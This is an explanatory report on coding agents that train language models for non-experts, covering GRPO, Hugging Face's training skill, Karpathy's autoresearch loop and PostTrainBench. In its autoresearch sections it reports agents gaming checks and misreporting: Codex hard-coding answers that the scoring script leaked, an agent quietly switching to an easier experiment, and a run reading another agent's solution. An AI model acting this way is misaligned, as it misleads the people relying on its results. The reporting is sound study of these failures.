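# Coding agents and reinforcement learning experiments run by non-experts

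## What a reinforcement learning experiment involves and what an agent takes over

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely next time. Developers of language models use RL in post-training, which is all the training after the first stage, when a model only learns to predict text. Until recently, running an RL experiment required someone who could write the training program, rent a suitable computer and work out why the program had crashed. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, can now do much of that work. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code, uses tools and works through a task in many steps, and the task can be to train another model.

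A non-expert here is a person who could not write or debug the training loop without the agent, whatever their other skills. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) instead defines non-experts by their lack of formal training in machine learning, which would include a self-taught engineer who has written such loops for years. What a person could do alone is a better test, though it is a matter of degree. For example, a web developer may read the agent's Python easily but not know what a healthy training run looks like, while a chemist may know how to check an answer but be unable to read the script. Most of the evidence on agents that train models comes from benchmarks and from people with some technical skill, so it applies only indirectly to complete novices.

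### The parts of a run

A run starts from an existing model, which may be a base model, trained only to predict text, or one that has already learned to follow instructions. Outside the large labs it is usually an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. The run also needs prompts, such as a few thousand mathematics problems. The model answers each prompt several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A reward function, either ordinary code or another model acting as judge, gives every rollout a numerical score. An update then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes RL training as alternating between sampling rollouts and updating the model. An evaluation on problems the model did not train on shows whether it has improved at anything besides collecting reward.

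The code for this can be very short. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for the company's free training tool, opens with a script of about ten lines. The script specifies a model of half a billion parameters, a public set of mathematics problems and a ready-made function that checks answers, and leaves every other setting at its default. Running it takes about a day on eight GPUs, the processors used for training. The script includes no evaluation.

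### How scores become learning

The method in that script, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO does without the second model and compares several rollouts for the same prompt with each other. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

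$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a rollout's text more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every word of a rollout receives the same advantage, so training also reinforces muddled reasoning that leads to a right answer.

Suppose the model tries one problem four times and scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and each score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. This uses the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides by the group size. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the update favours the first and last attempts over the middle two.

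If all four attempts score 1, the mean is 1 and every difference from it is 0, so every advantage is 0 too. Four scores of 0 give the same result. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.) As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from equal scores, however many of the rollouts were wrong. *DAPO* (2025) proposes sampling extra prompts and discarding those whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. Hugging Face's tool logs the share of groups with equal scores, but a user who doesn't know that this number matters will see no error message and will keep paying for the run by the hour.

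The division also magnifies small differences between scores. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 become +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same result as if two attempts had been right and two wrong. When a judge model assigns the scores, small arbitrary variations in its scoring can therefore affect training as much as a real difference in quality. Hugging Face warns that the scaling may bias training according to the difficulty of the question, and lets users switch it off.

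The method also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04 and used 64 rollouts for each question. Hugging Face sets the weight to zero by default because later studies found the penalty unnecessary. That may well be right, but a user who accepts the defaults leaves out the penalty without knowing it was an option.

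Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler alternative to RL and often the step before it. Someone collects prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods as training on weighted texts. In SFT, people select the texts, and each has a weight of 1. In GRPO, the model generates the texts, and each weight depends on the reward and can be negative. RL can therefore work without example answers, as long as there is a way to score the model's own. But the model must already succeed occasionally, because it learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. A round of SFT can make it good enough to start RL.

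LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), reduces the memory either method needs by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. It replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, and training changes only B and A. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds almost 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536, or one for every 256 in the table. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

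### Which decisions the agent can make

In December 2025 Hugging Face released a set of packaged instructions that let a coding agent run such training on rented GPUs. According to Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), the agent works from a request of a sentence or so, and its demonstration, a small SFT run, cost about thirty cents. Set against the list of things an expert has to decide, the division of labour looks roughly like this:

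| Decision | Can the agent make it? |
|---|---|
| Is the data in the right format? | Yes, and it can write code to convert it |
| Which GPU, and for how long? | Yes, with an estimate of the cost |
| LoRA or full training? | Yes; Hugging Face's instructions switch to LoRA above 3 billion parameters |
| What goes in the script and its settings? | Yes, though a script that runs may still be wrong |
| Why did the job crash? | Usually, from the logs |
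| What should earn a reward? | Not without knowing what the user wants |
| How will anyone tell whether it worked? | It can run a test, but the user has to say what success is |
| What may the agent and the model touch? | No; the accounts, money and risks are the user's |

Some requests do not specify a reward. One of Hugging Face's examples is a request for a mathematics model trained with GRPO on a named set of school problems. The agent can supply the reward itself because every problem has a known answer, so a mechanical check can compute the reward. This is called a verifiable reward. A request for a model that writes kinder emails comes with no known answers to check against. The agent can write instructions for a judge model, but it has to guess what the user means by "kind". Better tools still leave this decision to people. For example, Microsoft Research's *Agent Lightning* adds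 RL to an existing agent with almost no change to its code, but the developer must still define the reward.

A reward function can score answers wrongly even when it has an answer key. A sample function in Hugging Face's manual extracts the text from the box around the final answer and compares it with the key character by character, so an answer of 2.0 scores zero if the key has 2. The function also stops reading at the first closing brace, so it cuts off part of a correct fraction in standard mathematical notation and scores that zero too. Another sample in the manual labels its programming tasks "code", but the reward function looks for "coding" and so never scores them. An agent can find such errors without knowing what the user wants, by running the function on a few answers whose correct score is obvious. The user can easily ask for this test but may forget to.

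Experts are not reliably good at choosing rewards either. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experienced practitioners to write reward functions for a simulated creature that should spend as much time as possible well fed, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. For 53% of them, the strategy that earned the most reward differed significantly from what they had intended. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

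There is little evidence on how well novices specify rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise specified rewards about as correctly as they specified goals, although they much preferred specifying goals. The tasks were simple and the interfaces easy to use, and the study did not compare novices with experts. Neither experiment involved language models. It is therefore unclear how much expertise helps. Expertise does not guarantee a correct reward, and the person running the experiment still has to choose one when an agent handles the code.

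Limits on access matter for both the coding agent and the model in training. The coding agent works with the user's credentials, and Hugging Face's set-up requires a token that permits writing to the user's account. The model in training may also have tools, because the manual's trainer accepts ordinary Python functions for it to call during rollouts. Wolfe advises running every rollout in its own isolated environment, because an attempt that edits a file or a database can spoil the others. Such an environment, called a sandbox, limits what running code can reach. It also protects everything outside the experiment if someone has set its limits to do so.

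### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

Reward misspecification means that the reward function does not measure what its author wants. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward or the test instead of doing the task. A reward function can be misspecified for years without any model exploiting the flaw.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat race that shows the difference between a misspecified reward and a reward hack. The reward was misspecified because the game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress towards the finish. People played under the same scoring and still raced. OpenAI's RL agent hacked the reward by circling in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the race, but scored on average 20%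 more than human players.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a stand-in for the true goal, and some measured the true goal in only part of the system. Training lowered performance on the true goal in five of the nine cases. More capable agents tended to earn more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, so a reward that was good enough for a weak model may fail with a stronger one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such failures to the task description rather than the learning algorithm, which is working as designed when it finds a loophole.

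Theoretical results give little hope of designing a reward that is guaranteed to be safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, across all possible strategies, including randomised ones, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which hacking has occurred when the trained model does worse on the true goal than the model it started from. Anyone who can measure the true goal, even by hand on fifty examples, can run that comparison. The standard is lenient, though, because a model that cheats on a tenth of its tasks and improves on the rest would pass.

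### Four kinds of harm

A badly run experiment can do harm in four ways, and it helps to distinguish them because evidence for one can be evidence against another.

1. Its owner wastes money and believes something false. The rewards were all equal, or the score rose because of a hack, and the owner reports an improvement that is not there.
2. Someone puts a faulty model to use. How bad this is depends almost entirely on the use: a poor chess commentator is a nuisance, and a model that sorts job applications by a broken criterion is not.
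3. The coding agent, the model in training or the finished model acts on outside systems. It might delete files, spend money, publish private data or get into somebody else's computer. The training does not have to succeed for this to happen.
4. The run produces a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computers.

The last of these requires training that works. If agents write poor training code, a dangerous capability becomes less likely and a false conclusion more likely.

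## Training a model by conversation: Hugging Face Skills

Besides its free training tool, Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where people publish models and datasets, and rents out GPUs. In December 2025, it released what it calls a skill, a folder of instructions and example scripts that a coding agent reads when a task calls for it. The skill connects the training tool, the Hub and the GPUs, and it works with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

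### One run, from request to published model

The Hugging Face tutorial requires a paid Hugging Face account. In it, the user asks Claude Code to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 600 million parameters, on a public set of problems and solutions from the programming contest site Codeforces. The user specifies a model, a dataset and a purpose (instruction following) but no training method, so the agent picks SFT, which suits a collection of worked solutions.

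The agent first checks the dataset, because training programs need columns with particular names. It runs a short script that inspects the data and lists the training methods that can use it. The script runs on an ordinary processor and costs a fraction of a cent.

For a model this small, the agent chooses the cheapest suitable GPU, at about $0.75 an hour. It then shows the user a plan with the training method (SFT), the expected time (about 20 minutes), the cost (about $0.30) and the model's name on the Hub, and asks whether to submit the job. The user can change any part of the plan or ask for a trial on 100 examples. Hugging Face recommends a trial before any long job, because a $0.50 trial can expose an error that would otherwise waste $30.

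After the user approves, the job runs on Hugging Face's machines and the user can close the terminal. A web page plots the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. The user can also ask the agent about the job's progress, and it reads the logs and replies with the current step, the loss and the time left. When the job ends, the model is on the Hub, and the user can load it with a few lines of code.

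The demonstration ends without testing the model, so it shows that a training run can cost thirty cents but not that the run improved the model. A follow-up, Hugging Face's *Codex is Open Sourcing AI models* (2025), includes a test. The user asks Codex to keep a written report and to measure the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The user names only the training dataset, and Codex chooses a decontaminated version of it, filtered to keep out test questions.

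The original model solved 30.6% of the problems at the first attempt and the trained model solved 34.2%, a gain of about six problems. But with only 164 problems, each score has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, as large as the gain, so the difference could easily be luck. The agent's report lists the two scores in a table without a margin of error, and a non-expert would reasonably read the difference as an improvement.

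### What a request for RL leaves out

The tutorial's GRPO request is just as short. It reads "Train a math reasoning model using GRPO" and then names the GSM8K dataset and the same small Qwen model. Hugging Face says that GRPO is more complex than SFT but that the configuration is similar, which is true of most settings. But the user hasn't specified the reward, how many rollouts each problem gets, how long an answer may be, when to stop, or how to test the result.

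GSM8K is about the easiest case for a reward because its answers are known, but some details still matter. The trainer needs a column named "prompt", which is named "question" in GSM8K. The answer column holds a whole worked solution, with the final number at the end after a row of hash marks. A reward function that compares the model's number with the whole solution will score every rollout zero, and the model will learn nothing. A good agent will probably avoid this mistake, and a user who knows to check the average reward will spot it within minutes.

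The tutorial describes a healthy run as one in which the loss steadily falls. That is sound advice for SFT, but in GRPO the advantages within each group add up to zero, so under the default settings the loss stays close to zero whether or not the model is improving. The graphs worth watching in GRPO are the average reward and the average answer length, both of which Hugging Face logs.

The skill also includes a GRPO script for the agent to copy. Hugging Face labels this script "production-ready" but recommends a different one for most uses. The December 2025 version loads the problems and the model, sets the learning rate and arranges the upload, but it does not pass a reward function to the trainer. The trainer's manual lists the reward function as a required argument, so the script should stop with an error before training starts.

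That failure is obvious and does little harm. But the agent's job includes fixing crashes, and fixing this one means writing a reward function, which determines what the model will learn. The agent may well write one without mentioning that it has made that choice. If it looks in the manual for an example, the first one it finds gives higher scores to longer answers. Hugging Face includes that function to show the required format, and a model trained with it would become long-winded while its reward rose steadily.

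### Prices and the largest model

The tutorial gives a price for a whole run, while the June 2026 version of the main instruction file for Hugging Face's *huggingface-llm-trainer* skill lists hourly GPU prices.

| Parameters | Whole run (2025 tutorial) | GPU per hour (2026 instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | $1–2 | about $0.75 |
| 1–3 billion | $5–15 | $1.50–2.50 |
| 3–7 billion | $15–40, with LoRA | $3.50–5 |
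| 7–13 billion | Not suitable | $5–10, with LoRA |
| Over 13 billion | Not suitable | $10–20, with LoRA |

The tutorial first says the skill can train models of up to 70 billion parameters, but later says it is unsuitable for models above 7 billion. A reader asked in the comments which was correct, and nobody answered there. The Codex follow-up gives the range as 0.5 to 7 billion, so the lower limit was probably right at the time. The 2026 instructions cover larger models, and for those above 13 billion they recommend Unsloth, a training library that needs about 60% less GPU memory.

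The prices for a whole run are not broken down by method, but RL is likely to cost more than SFT because the model has to write out all its attempts. According to Hugging Face's manual, generating these attempts is often the main bottleneck. The manual's ten-line GRPO example runs for a day on eight GPUs, which is 192 GPU-hours. Even at the price of the cheapest GPU in the table, that comes to $144 for a model in the $1–2 band. The example uses about 103,000 problems. Training on a few thousand would cost far less, though probably still more than two dollars.

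### What the skill checks

Most of the 2026 instructions deal with jobs that crash or lose their results. Hugging Face says badly formatted data causes more than half of training failures, and estimates that a failed job wastes $1–10 and up to an hour, while checking the format costs about a cent. If a job runs out of memory, the agent should try smaller batches first and a bigger GPU last. The agent should also raise the default 30-minute time limit, because a job that overruns loses all unsaved work. These problems would have stopped many beginners, and the advice is specific enough to use.

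The main file has no advice on choosing a reward or on deciding whether a finished model is fit to publish. The rented machine deletes its files when the job ends, so the agent has to upload the model to the Hub to keep it. By default, that upload also publishes the model, before anyone has tried it out. A user can make the upload private, but the file mentions that setting only as a remedy for failed uploads. Two readers of the tutorial asked whether their models would be public, and again got no answer in the comments. Publication hardly matters for a tiny mathematics model, but a model trained on a company's conversations with its customers, another of the tutorial's examples, could repeat parts of those conversations.

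The agent is also less certain to check with the user before submitting a job than the tutorial suggests, and this check is the user's main chance to catch a mistake. The 2026 instructions require the agent to write the script and submit the job immediately when a user asks for training. It should offer a cost estimate first if the job will take more than an hour or cost more than $5, yet the sample reply in the same file describes a two-hour, $10 job that is already running. Depending on the user's settings, the coding agent may still ask permission before it submits anything.

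Hugging Face also tells the agent not to check on a running job until the user asks. For quick trials on the smallest GPUs, it suggests skipping evaluation to save about 40% of the memory, so a beginner's cheap first run is the most likely to finish without any evidence that it worked.

A sentence or two in the instructions could help. Orchestra Research, which publishes skills for AI research, tells agents not to use GRPO for tasks without a clear reward signal. An agent that follows this rule would at least pause over a request for kinder emails. The group also wrote *Trl Fine Tuning*, which brings the same training methods to Hermes Agent.

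### Other tools that lower the barrier

AgentJet, a training framework from Alibaba's model platform ModelScope, takes the conversational approach further into RL. Its demonstration trains a 7-billion-parameter model to play a party game. Most players receive one secret word, such as "apple", while the spies receive a similar one, such as "pear". Players take turns describing their word, then vote on whom to eliminate. The author wrote no code, but the prompt is about a page long and covers the rules, the hardware, the batch size and how to debug. Half a line of it defines the reward as 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The rules also forbid players to say their word outright, but because the reward depends only on winning, that rule is enforced only if the coding agent built it into the game.

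The agent wrote the game, 200 made-up scenarios and the training script, and made two mistakes. The first showed up on the monitoring screen: the system needed 16 games to begin learning, but it had collected 140 and still had not started. The agent had left every game's identifier blank, so the program counted all 140 as a single task. The second mistake was harder to notice. The model in training was supposed to play the civilians and a stronger model the spies, but the logs showed a spy on the civilian team. Training was already under way by then and could have continued to the end with this error.

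The author described each fault in a sentence or two, the agent fixed it, and the reward began to rise. This is fairly convincing evidence that a person can run RL without writing code, but much weaker evidence that a non-expert can, because the author knew what both screens should have looked like. The demonstration also ends with the rising reward and does not test the model against new opponents.

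Managed services remove a different obstacle, the hardware. Weights & Biases' *Introducing Serverless RL* (2025) announced a service in which the customer writes the task environment and the agent's code, while the company supplies the GPUs and charges by the amount of text generated. The customer can use a ready-made judge, RULER, to assign the rewards, which the company says addresses the difficulty of designing a reward. RULER spares the customer from writing a scoring program, but the rewards still depend on how well it infers what the customer wants.

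AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already let customers select RL with verifiable rewards from a menu. By December 2026, according to AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI*, experts could also write their own training loop and reward function while Amazon ran the GPUs, and other customers could describe a task to an agent in plain language. The agent works in nearly the opposite order to Hugging Face's skill. It builds an evaluation from the customer's data before it scores any model, and passes doubtful examples to the customer's experts. It then tries the cheapest remedy first, which may be a better prompt with no training, and asks for approval before steps that cost money. This is AWS's own description, and it includes no results from inexperienced users. Still, users who have to define a good answer before training starts are less likely to be fooled by a rising reward afterwards.

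### Who uses these tools

The available figures count installations, not how often people use the skills. The plugin's page in Anthropic's Claude directory, *Hugging Face Skills*, showed 34,575 installs in November 2026. Several of the plugin's eight skills, such as managing datasets or publishing papers, involve no training. The training skill alone, Hugging Face's *huggingface-llm-trainer*, had about 2,400 installs on the directory skills.sh, which first listed it in March 2026. Neither count separates RL from SFT or beginners from professionals.

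The companies mostly address people with technical jobs. Hugging Face's Codex tutorial describes engineers delegating experiments, Weights & Biases refers to AI engineers, and AWS recommends SageMaker to machine learning teams and a simpler service, Bedrock, to application developers. One comment under the first Hugging Face tutorial describes researchers at the company Sionic AI who were already using Claude Code to write their training scripts and search for good settings overnight. These researchers could have done the work themselves, only more slowly. The questions about whether a model would be public may have come from less experienced users, but a few comments aren't enough to tell how many such users there are or how their runs turned out.

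## An agent that experiments overnight: Karpathy's autoresearch

In Hugging Face's tutorial, a person approves each training job before it starts. Andrej Karpathy's program *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, removes this step. A coding agent changes a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change and starts again, about 100 times a night. Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla.

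### Three files and one score

Three files matter in the program:

- `prepare.py` downloads the training text and contains the evaluation. Nobody is supposed to edit it during a run.
- `train.py`, about 630 lines long, contains the model and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it.
- `program.md` contains the human's instructions to the agent, in plain English.

The small model has about 50 million parameters and learns from scratch to predict web text. Its score is the number of bits per byte it needs on validation text, which it never trains on:

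$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss on the text}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

Lower scores are better. A model that guesses at random scores about 8, and the unmodified script reaches about 1.00 in five minutes. *How to Build an AI Agent That Runs its Own LLM Experiments* (Gupta, 2026) describes an improvement of 0.005 as a small but real win.

The agent saves each change in a version history before it trains. It keeps the change if the score falls and otherwise resets the script to the previous version. If a run crashes, the agent reads the end of the log and tries to fix the problem, giving up after a few attempts. Karpathy also asks it to prefer simple code, so a gain of 0.001 does not justify twenty awkward new lines. Every run trains for five minutes, so scores can be compared between experiments on one machine but not between different machines, because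 a faster GPU processes more text in that time.

### Why a search can go wrong like RL

Autoresearch is a search guided by a score, not RL on a model. The coding agent's parameters never change, the small model learns by predicting text, and the score is used only to choose which version of the script to keep. But a flawed score causes the same trouble as in RL, because the loop keeps any change that improves the score, regardless of why it does.

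Bits per byte is harder to cheat than most rewards, but it only measures how well a model predicts text after five minutes of training on one particular GPU. This favours changes that fit more training steps into that time. Someone who wants to train a model for a week may need different settings.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of loop with a weaker score. The agents had to write a program that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person has recited. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs of up to an hour. The scoring script used recordings that the agents could see, and it printed the correct verses whenever a program missed them. Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into each of its final programs, including answers to individual recordings, while Claude wrote none. Codex's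 error score averaged 0.007 against Claude's 0.078, so anyone going by the score would have chosen the programs with memorised answers.

The instructions didn't forbid this, and the loophole was accidental. The researchers then set aside 107 recordings for a final test, stopped printing the answers, told both agents about the hidden test and isolated the runs from each other. After these changes, the memorising stopped. On the hidden recordings, Codex's programs were slightly better than Claude's at finding and splitting verses, although one of them mistook ordinary speech for recitation. The earlier high score had exaggerated Codex's lead, but its programs were good.

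### What the runs achieved

In Karpathy's best-supported result, the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found about 20 improvements to a 12-layer model, mostly refinements such as better optimizer settings and starting weights. Karpathy then applied all of them to a 24-layer model, and the time it needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is stronger evidence than a falling validation score, because the agent selected the changes without using the larger model. It is evidence that the changes help when combined, though some of them may do nothing.

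Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments on a model for internal company data (Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*). Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch* says the gain was in validation scores. The percentage means little without the starting score and the amount of noise in the scores, and Kahn gives neither.

A run on a MacBook Air shows how much the size of an improvement can depend on the starting model. *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch* reports a 64% improvement, from 2.5471 to 0.9145, after 22 experiments on children's stories. The original model was too large for the laptop and completed only 21 training steps in five minutes. The agent cut it from 30.7 million parameters to 11.5 million, and the best version completed 3,274 steps in the same time. The model did go from producing gibberish to writing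 simple stories, but most of the 64% reflects how badly the first model suited the laptop.

The New Guard, a blog, describes a longer run on a laptop with a powerful gaming GPU. Claude Code ran 127 experiments in two sessions and lowered the score from 1.1396 to 1.0985, or 3.6%. During the second session, the agent repeated a run with a different seed, the number that determines random choices such as the model's starting weights, and found that this alone changed the score by about 0.005. The total gain of 0.041 is much larger than that, but the first 33 experiments had already reached 1.1001. The other 94, run overnight, improved the best score by only 0.0016. Even after measuring the variation between seeds, the agent kept a change that gained only 0.003.

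The most careful replication is *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* by Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026). They gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and ran every search three times, starting from a score of about 0.991. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, lowered the score to 0.9770 on average. The best of the older tuning methods, which choose settings statistically, without a language model, reached 0.9768. The difference between the two is far smaller than the variation between repeats.

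The agent's gains therefore replicate, but they are not unique to agents. Some critics had said that Karpathy merely rediscovered automated tuning. He replied that an agent able to write any code was in a different class from one of the older approaches, but on this task it was not, at least with the models of that time. The agent is still more practical for a non-expert, because the older methods required Ferreira and colleagues to choose sensible ranges for the settings by hand. Agents also depend heavily on the model behind them. One using a 0.8-billion-parameter model finished at 0.9910, no better than where it started.

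### How luck looks like progress

Karpathy's first published chart showed 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. A commenter in simonpure's Hacker News thread pointed out that the last improvement was a change of random seed from 42 to 137, which is not a better way to train a model. Garry's List nevertheless published the chart, in which green dots mark the kept changes, with the comment "Every green dot helped". Karpathy later reported that seed 137 did not help in a different session, and that another kept change, a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, did not reproduce either.

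Suppose an agent tries 100 changes and none has any real effect. Each score is then the true score plus a random error, and suppose the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The agent keeps the best result, so what matters is the luckiest error of the 100:

$$\text{expected false gain} = \kappa_K \, s, \qquad \kappa_4 \approx 1.03, \quad \kappa_{16} \approx 1.77, \quad \kappa_{100} \approx 2.5$$

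Here K is the number of changes. If s is 0.002, the best of 100 useless changes looks like an improvement of 0.005, which Gupta calls a small but real win.

The loop would also record several improvements along the way. The second score has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. For a starting score and 100 useless changes, these chances add up to about 4.2, so the log would show about four kept improvements and a steadily falling best score. For 83 experiments, the total is about four, far fewer than Karpathy's 15, so luck cannot explain all of his improvements.

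The problem is worse because most real changes are harmful rather than neutral. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions. They found that, after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace. In such a loop, a lucky score can lead the agent to keep a harmful change and log it as a gain.

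One remedy is to run the winner again with new seeds and ignore its original score. Averaging four new runs halves the noise and takes 20 minutes in autoresearch. The unmodified script also needs four new runs, because a single baseline score may be lucky or unlucky. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a program that measures the noise before the search begins and counts a gain only after re-running the top candidates with new seeds. An individual can do this kind of check too. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven more small models to test whether gains of 0.3% to 2% were only noise, and found that the starting weights alone made a considerable difference.

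Fresh seeds do not help if the agent has gradually fitted the script to the validation text, because every repeat uses the same text. The user needs a test set that neither the agent nor the loop has touched, and should score the first and final versions on it once, at the end. In Hu and Tang's experiments, final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points above the true accuracy when loops reused 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when they used 256. Testing on 64 untouched questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points. Autoresearch scores each model on far more text, so the problem is probably milder.

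### NVIDIA's version for RL

NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* applies the loop to post-training. The user writes no code. Codex works on one rented GPU with NVIDIA's RL software and three skills. The skills cover housekeeping on the machine, keeping a diary that persists through interruptions, and running the experiment loop. The agent took 40 minutes to an hour to get a first small RL run working.

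NVIDIA then asked Codex to build a new RL environment in which a 2-billion-parameter model counts stars of different colours in a picture. The request did not specify a reward, and Codex wrote one that gives partial credit. The untrained model earned an average reward of 0.71, although only 25% of its answers were completely right. A user who watched only the reward would have thought the model was much better at counting than it was.

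The main result is an increase in accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%, which came from SFT rather than RL. Codex proposed SFT because an earlier session had found that GRPO did not improve accuracy on this task, and SFT worked in under an hour. The overall gain is far too large to be luck, but the final step from 95.3% to 96.9% could be, since it amounts to one picture if Codex used the same 64 test pictures as for the baseline.

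In the RL example, Codex read a paper on the OAPL method, wrote the code and began a ten-hour campaign on mathematics problems. OAPL reached higher accuracy than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in fewer training steps, but used many more tokens. NVIDIA describes only one run, and a single RL run can be badly misleading. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) repeated one training update with five seeds and got success rates from 0.00 to 0.86 on the same skill. *Phantom Gains* (2026) found that a self-training method raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with two others. Running four new seeds takes 20 minutes in Karpathy's version, but repeating a ten-hour RL campaign four times takes 40 hours of GPU time. A non-expert on a small budget will be tempted to skip the repeats.

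### Permissions, and what a sleeping user misses

Karpathy tells users to start Claude or Codex in the program's folder "and disable all permissions", which means switching off the prompts that ask the user to approve the agent's actions. Gupta describes the evaluation file as locked, but the only lock in the published program is a written instruction, and charleslow remarks in notes on the code that it lacks any sophisticated harness. An agent with full access could edit the evaluation file, or anything else the user's account can reach.

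There are safer ways to run an agent. Askarbekuly and colleagues ran Codex without approval prompts but let it write only inside its own workspace. NVIDIA suggests starting with a mode that runs commands in a sandbox and reviews any request for wider access. *Athanor* (2026), a later system for unattended post-training research, uses services outside the agent's workspace to run the evaluation and remove leaked test questions.

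The instructions also forbid the agent to stop and ask whether to continue, because the human "might be asleep" (quoted by Verdent from `program.md`). A night of useless experiments on a laptop costs some electricity, but the bill for a rented GPU grows until somebody intervenes. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which adapts the loop for clinicians, sets a maximum number of experiments and kills any run that goes more than ten minutes over its allotted time. Beginners would benefit from copying both limits.

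Some problems don't show up in the scores. The New Guard's agent twice planned an ambitious experiment and quietly switched to an easier one, which the owner discovered only by reading the transcript. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' study, a Codex run used the shared version history to read another agent's unfinished solution, and Claude twice left notes for "future runs". The researchers discarded that Codex run and gave every later run a fresh copy of the files. A user who sees only the table of results in the morning would not know to discard such a run. Reading the log is also too late if the agent has already deleted files or acted on an outside system.

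Watching the agent overnight helps only if the user knows what to look for. NVIDIA warns that Codex sometimes repeats training runs that are too short to reveal anything, and says a human researcher should easily spot this. A non-expert might watch the same runs all night and think the agent was doing useful work.

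## Agents that train models unaided: PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents train models without human help. Each agent got a small base model, a test on which to improve it, internet access, one H100 (a powerful data-centre GPU) and ten hours. The agents received no starter code, training data or settings, and nobody answered their questions. Each had to find data, choose a method, write the training program and hand in a finished model. This is much like a request from a non-expert, except that experts wrote the instructions and chose the test.

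### The task and its rules

The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Two belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the others are Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The agents try to improve each model on seven tests:

- AIME 2025: competition mathematics
- GSM8K: school mathematics
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions
- HumanEval: short programming problems
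- BFCL: function calling, which means turning a request into a correct command for another program
- ArenaHard: creative writing
- HealthBench: conversations about health

That makes 28 tasks. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each task and the others once. A judge model grades the writing and health answers, and mechanical checks grade the rest.

The agents may not train on test questions, change the evaluation script or start from any other model. When a run ends, a judge model, GPT-5.1 Codex, checks the agent's code for test data and forbidden models. If it finds either, the run receives the untrained model's score.

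The overall score is a weighted average, in which the weight of each test depends on how much the official versions of the models, trained by their developers to follow instructions, improve on the base models:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

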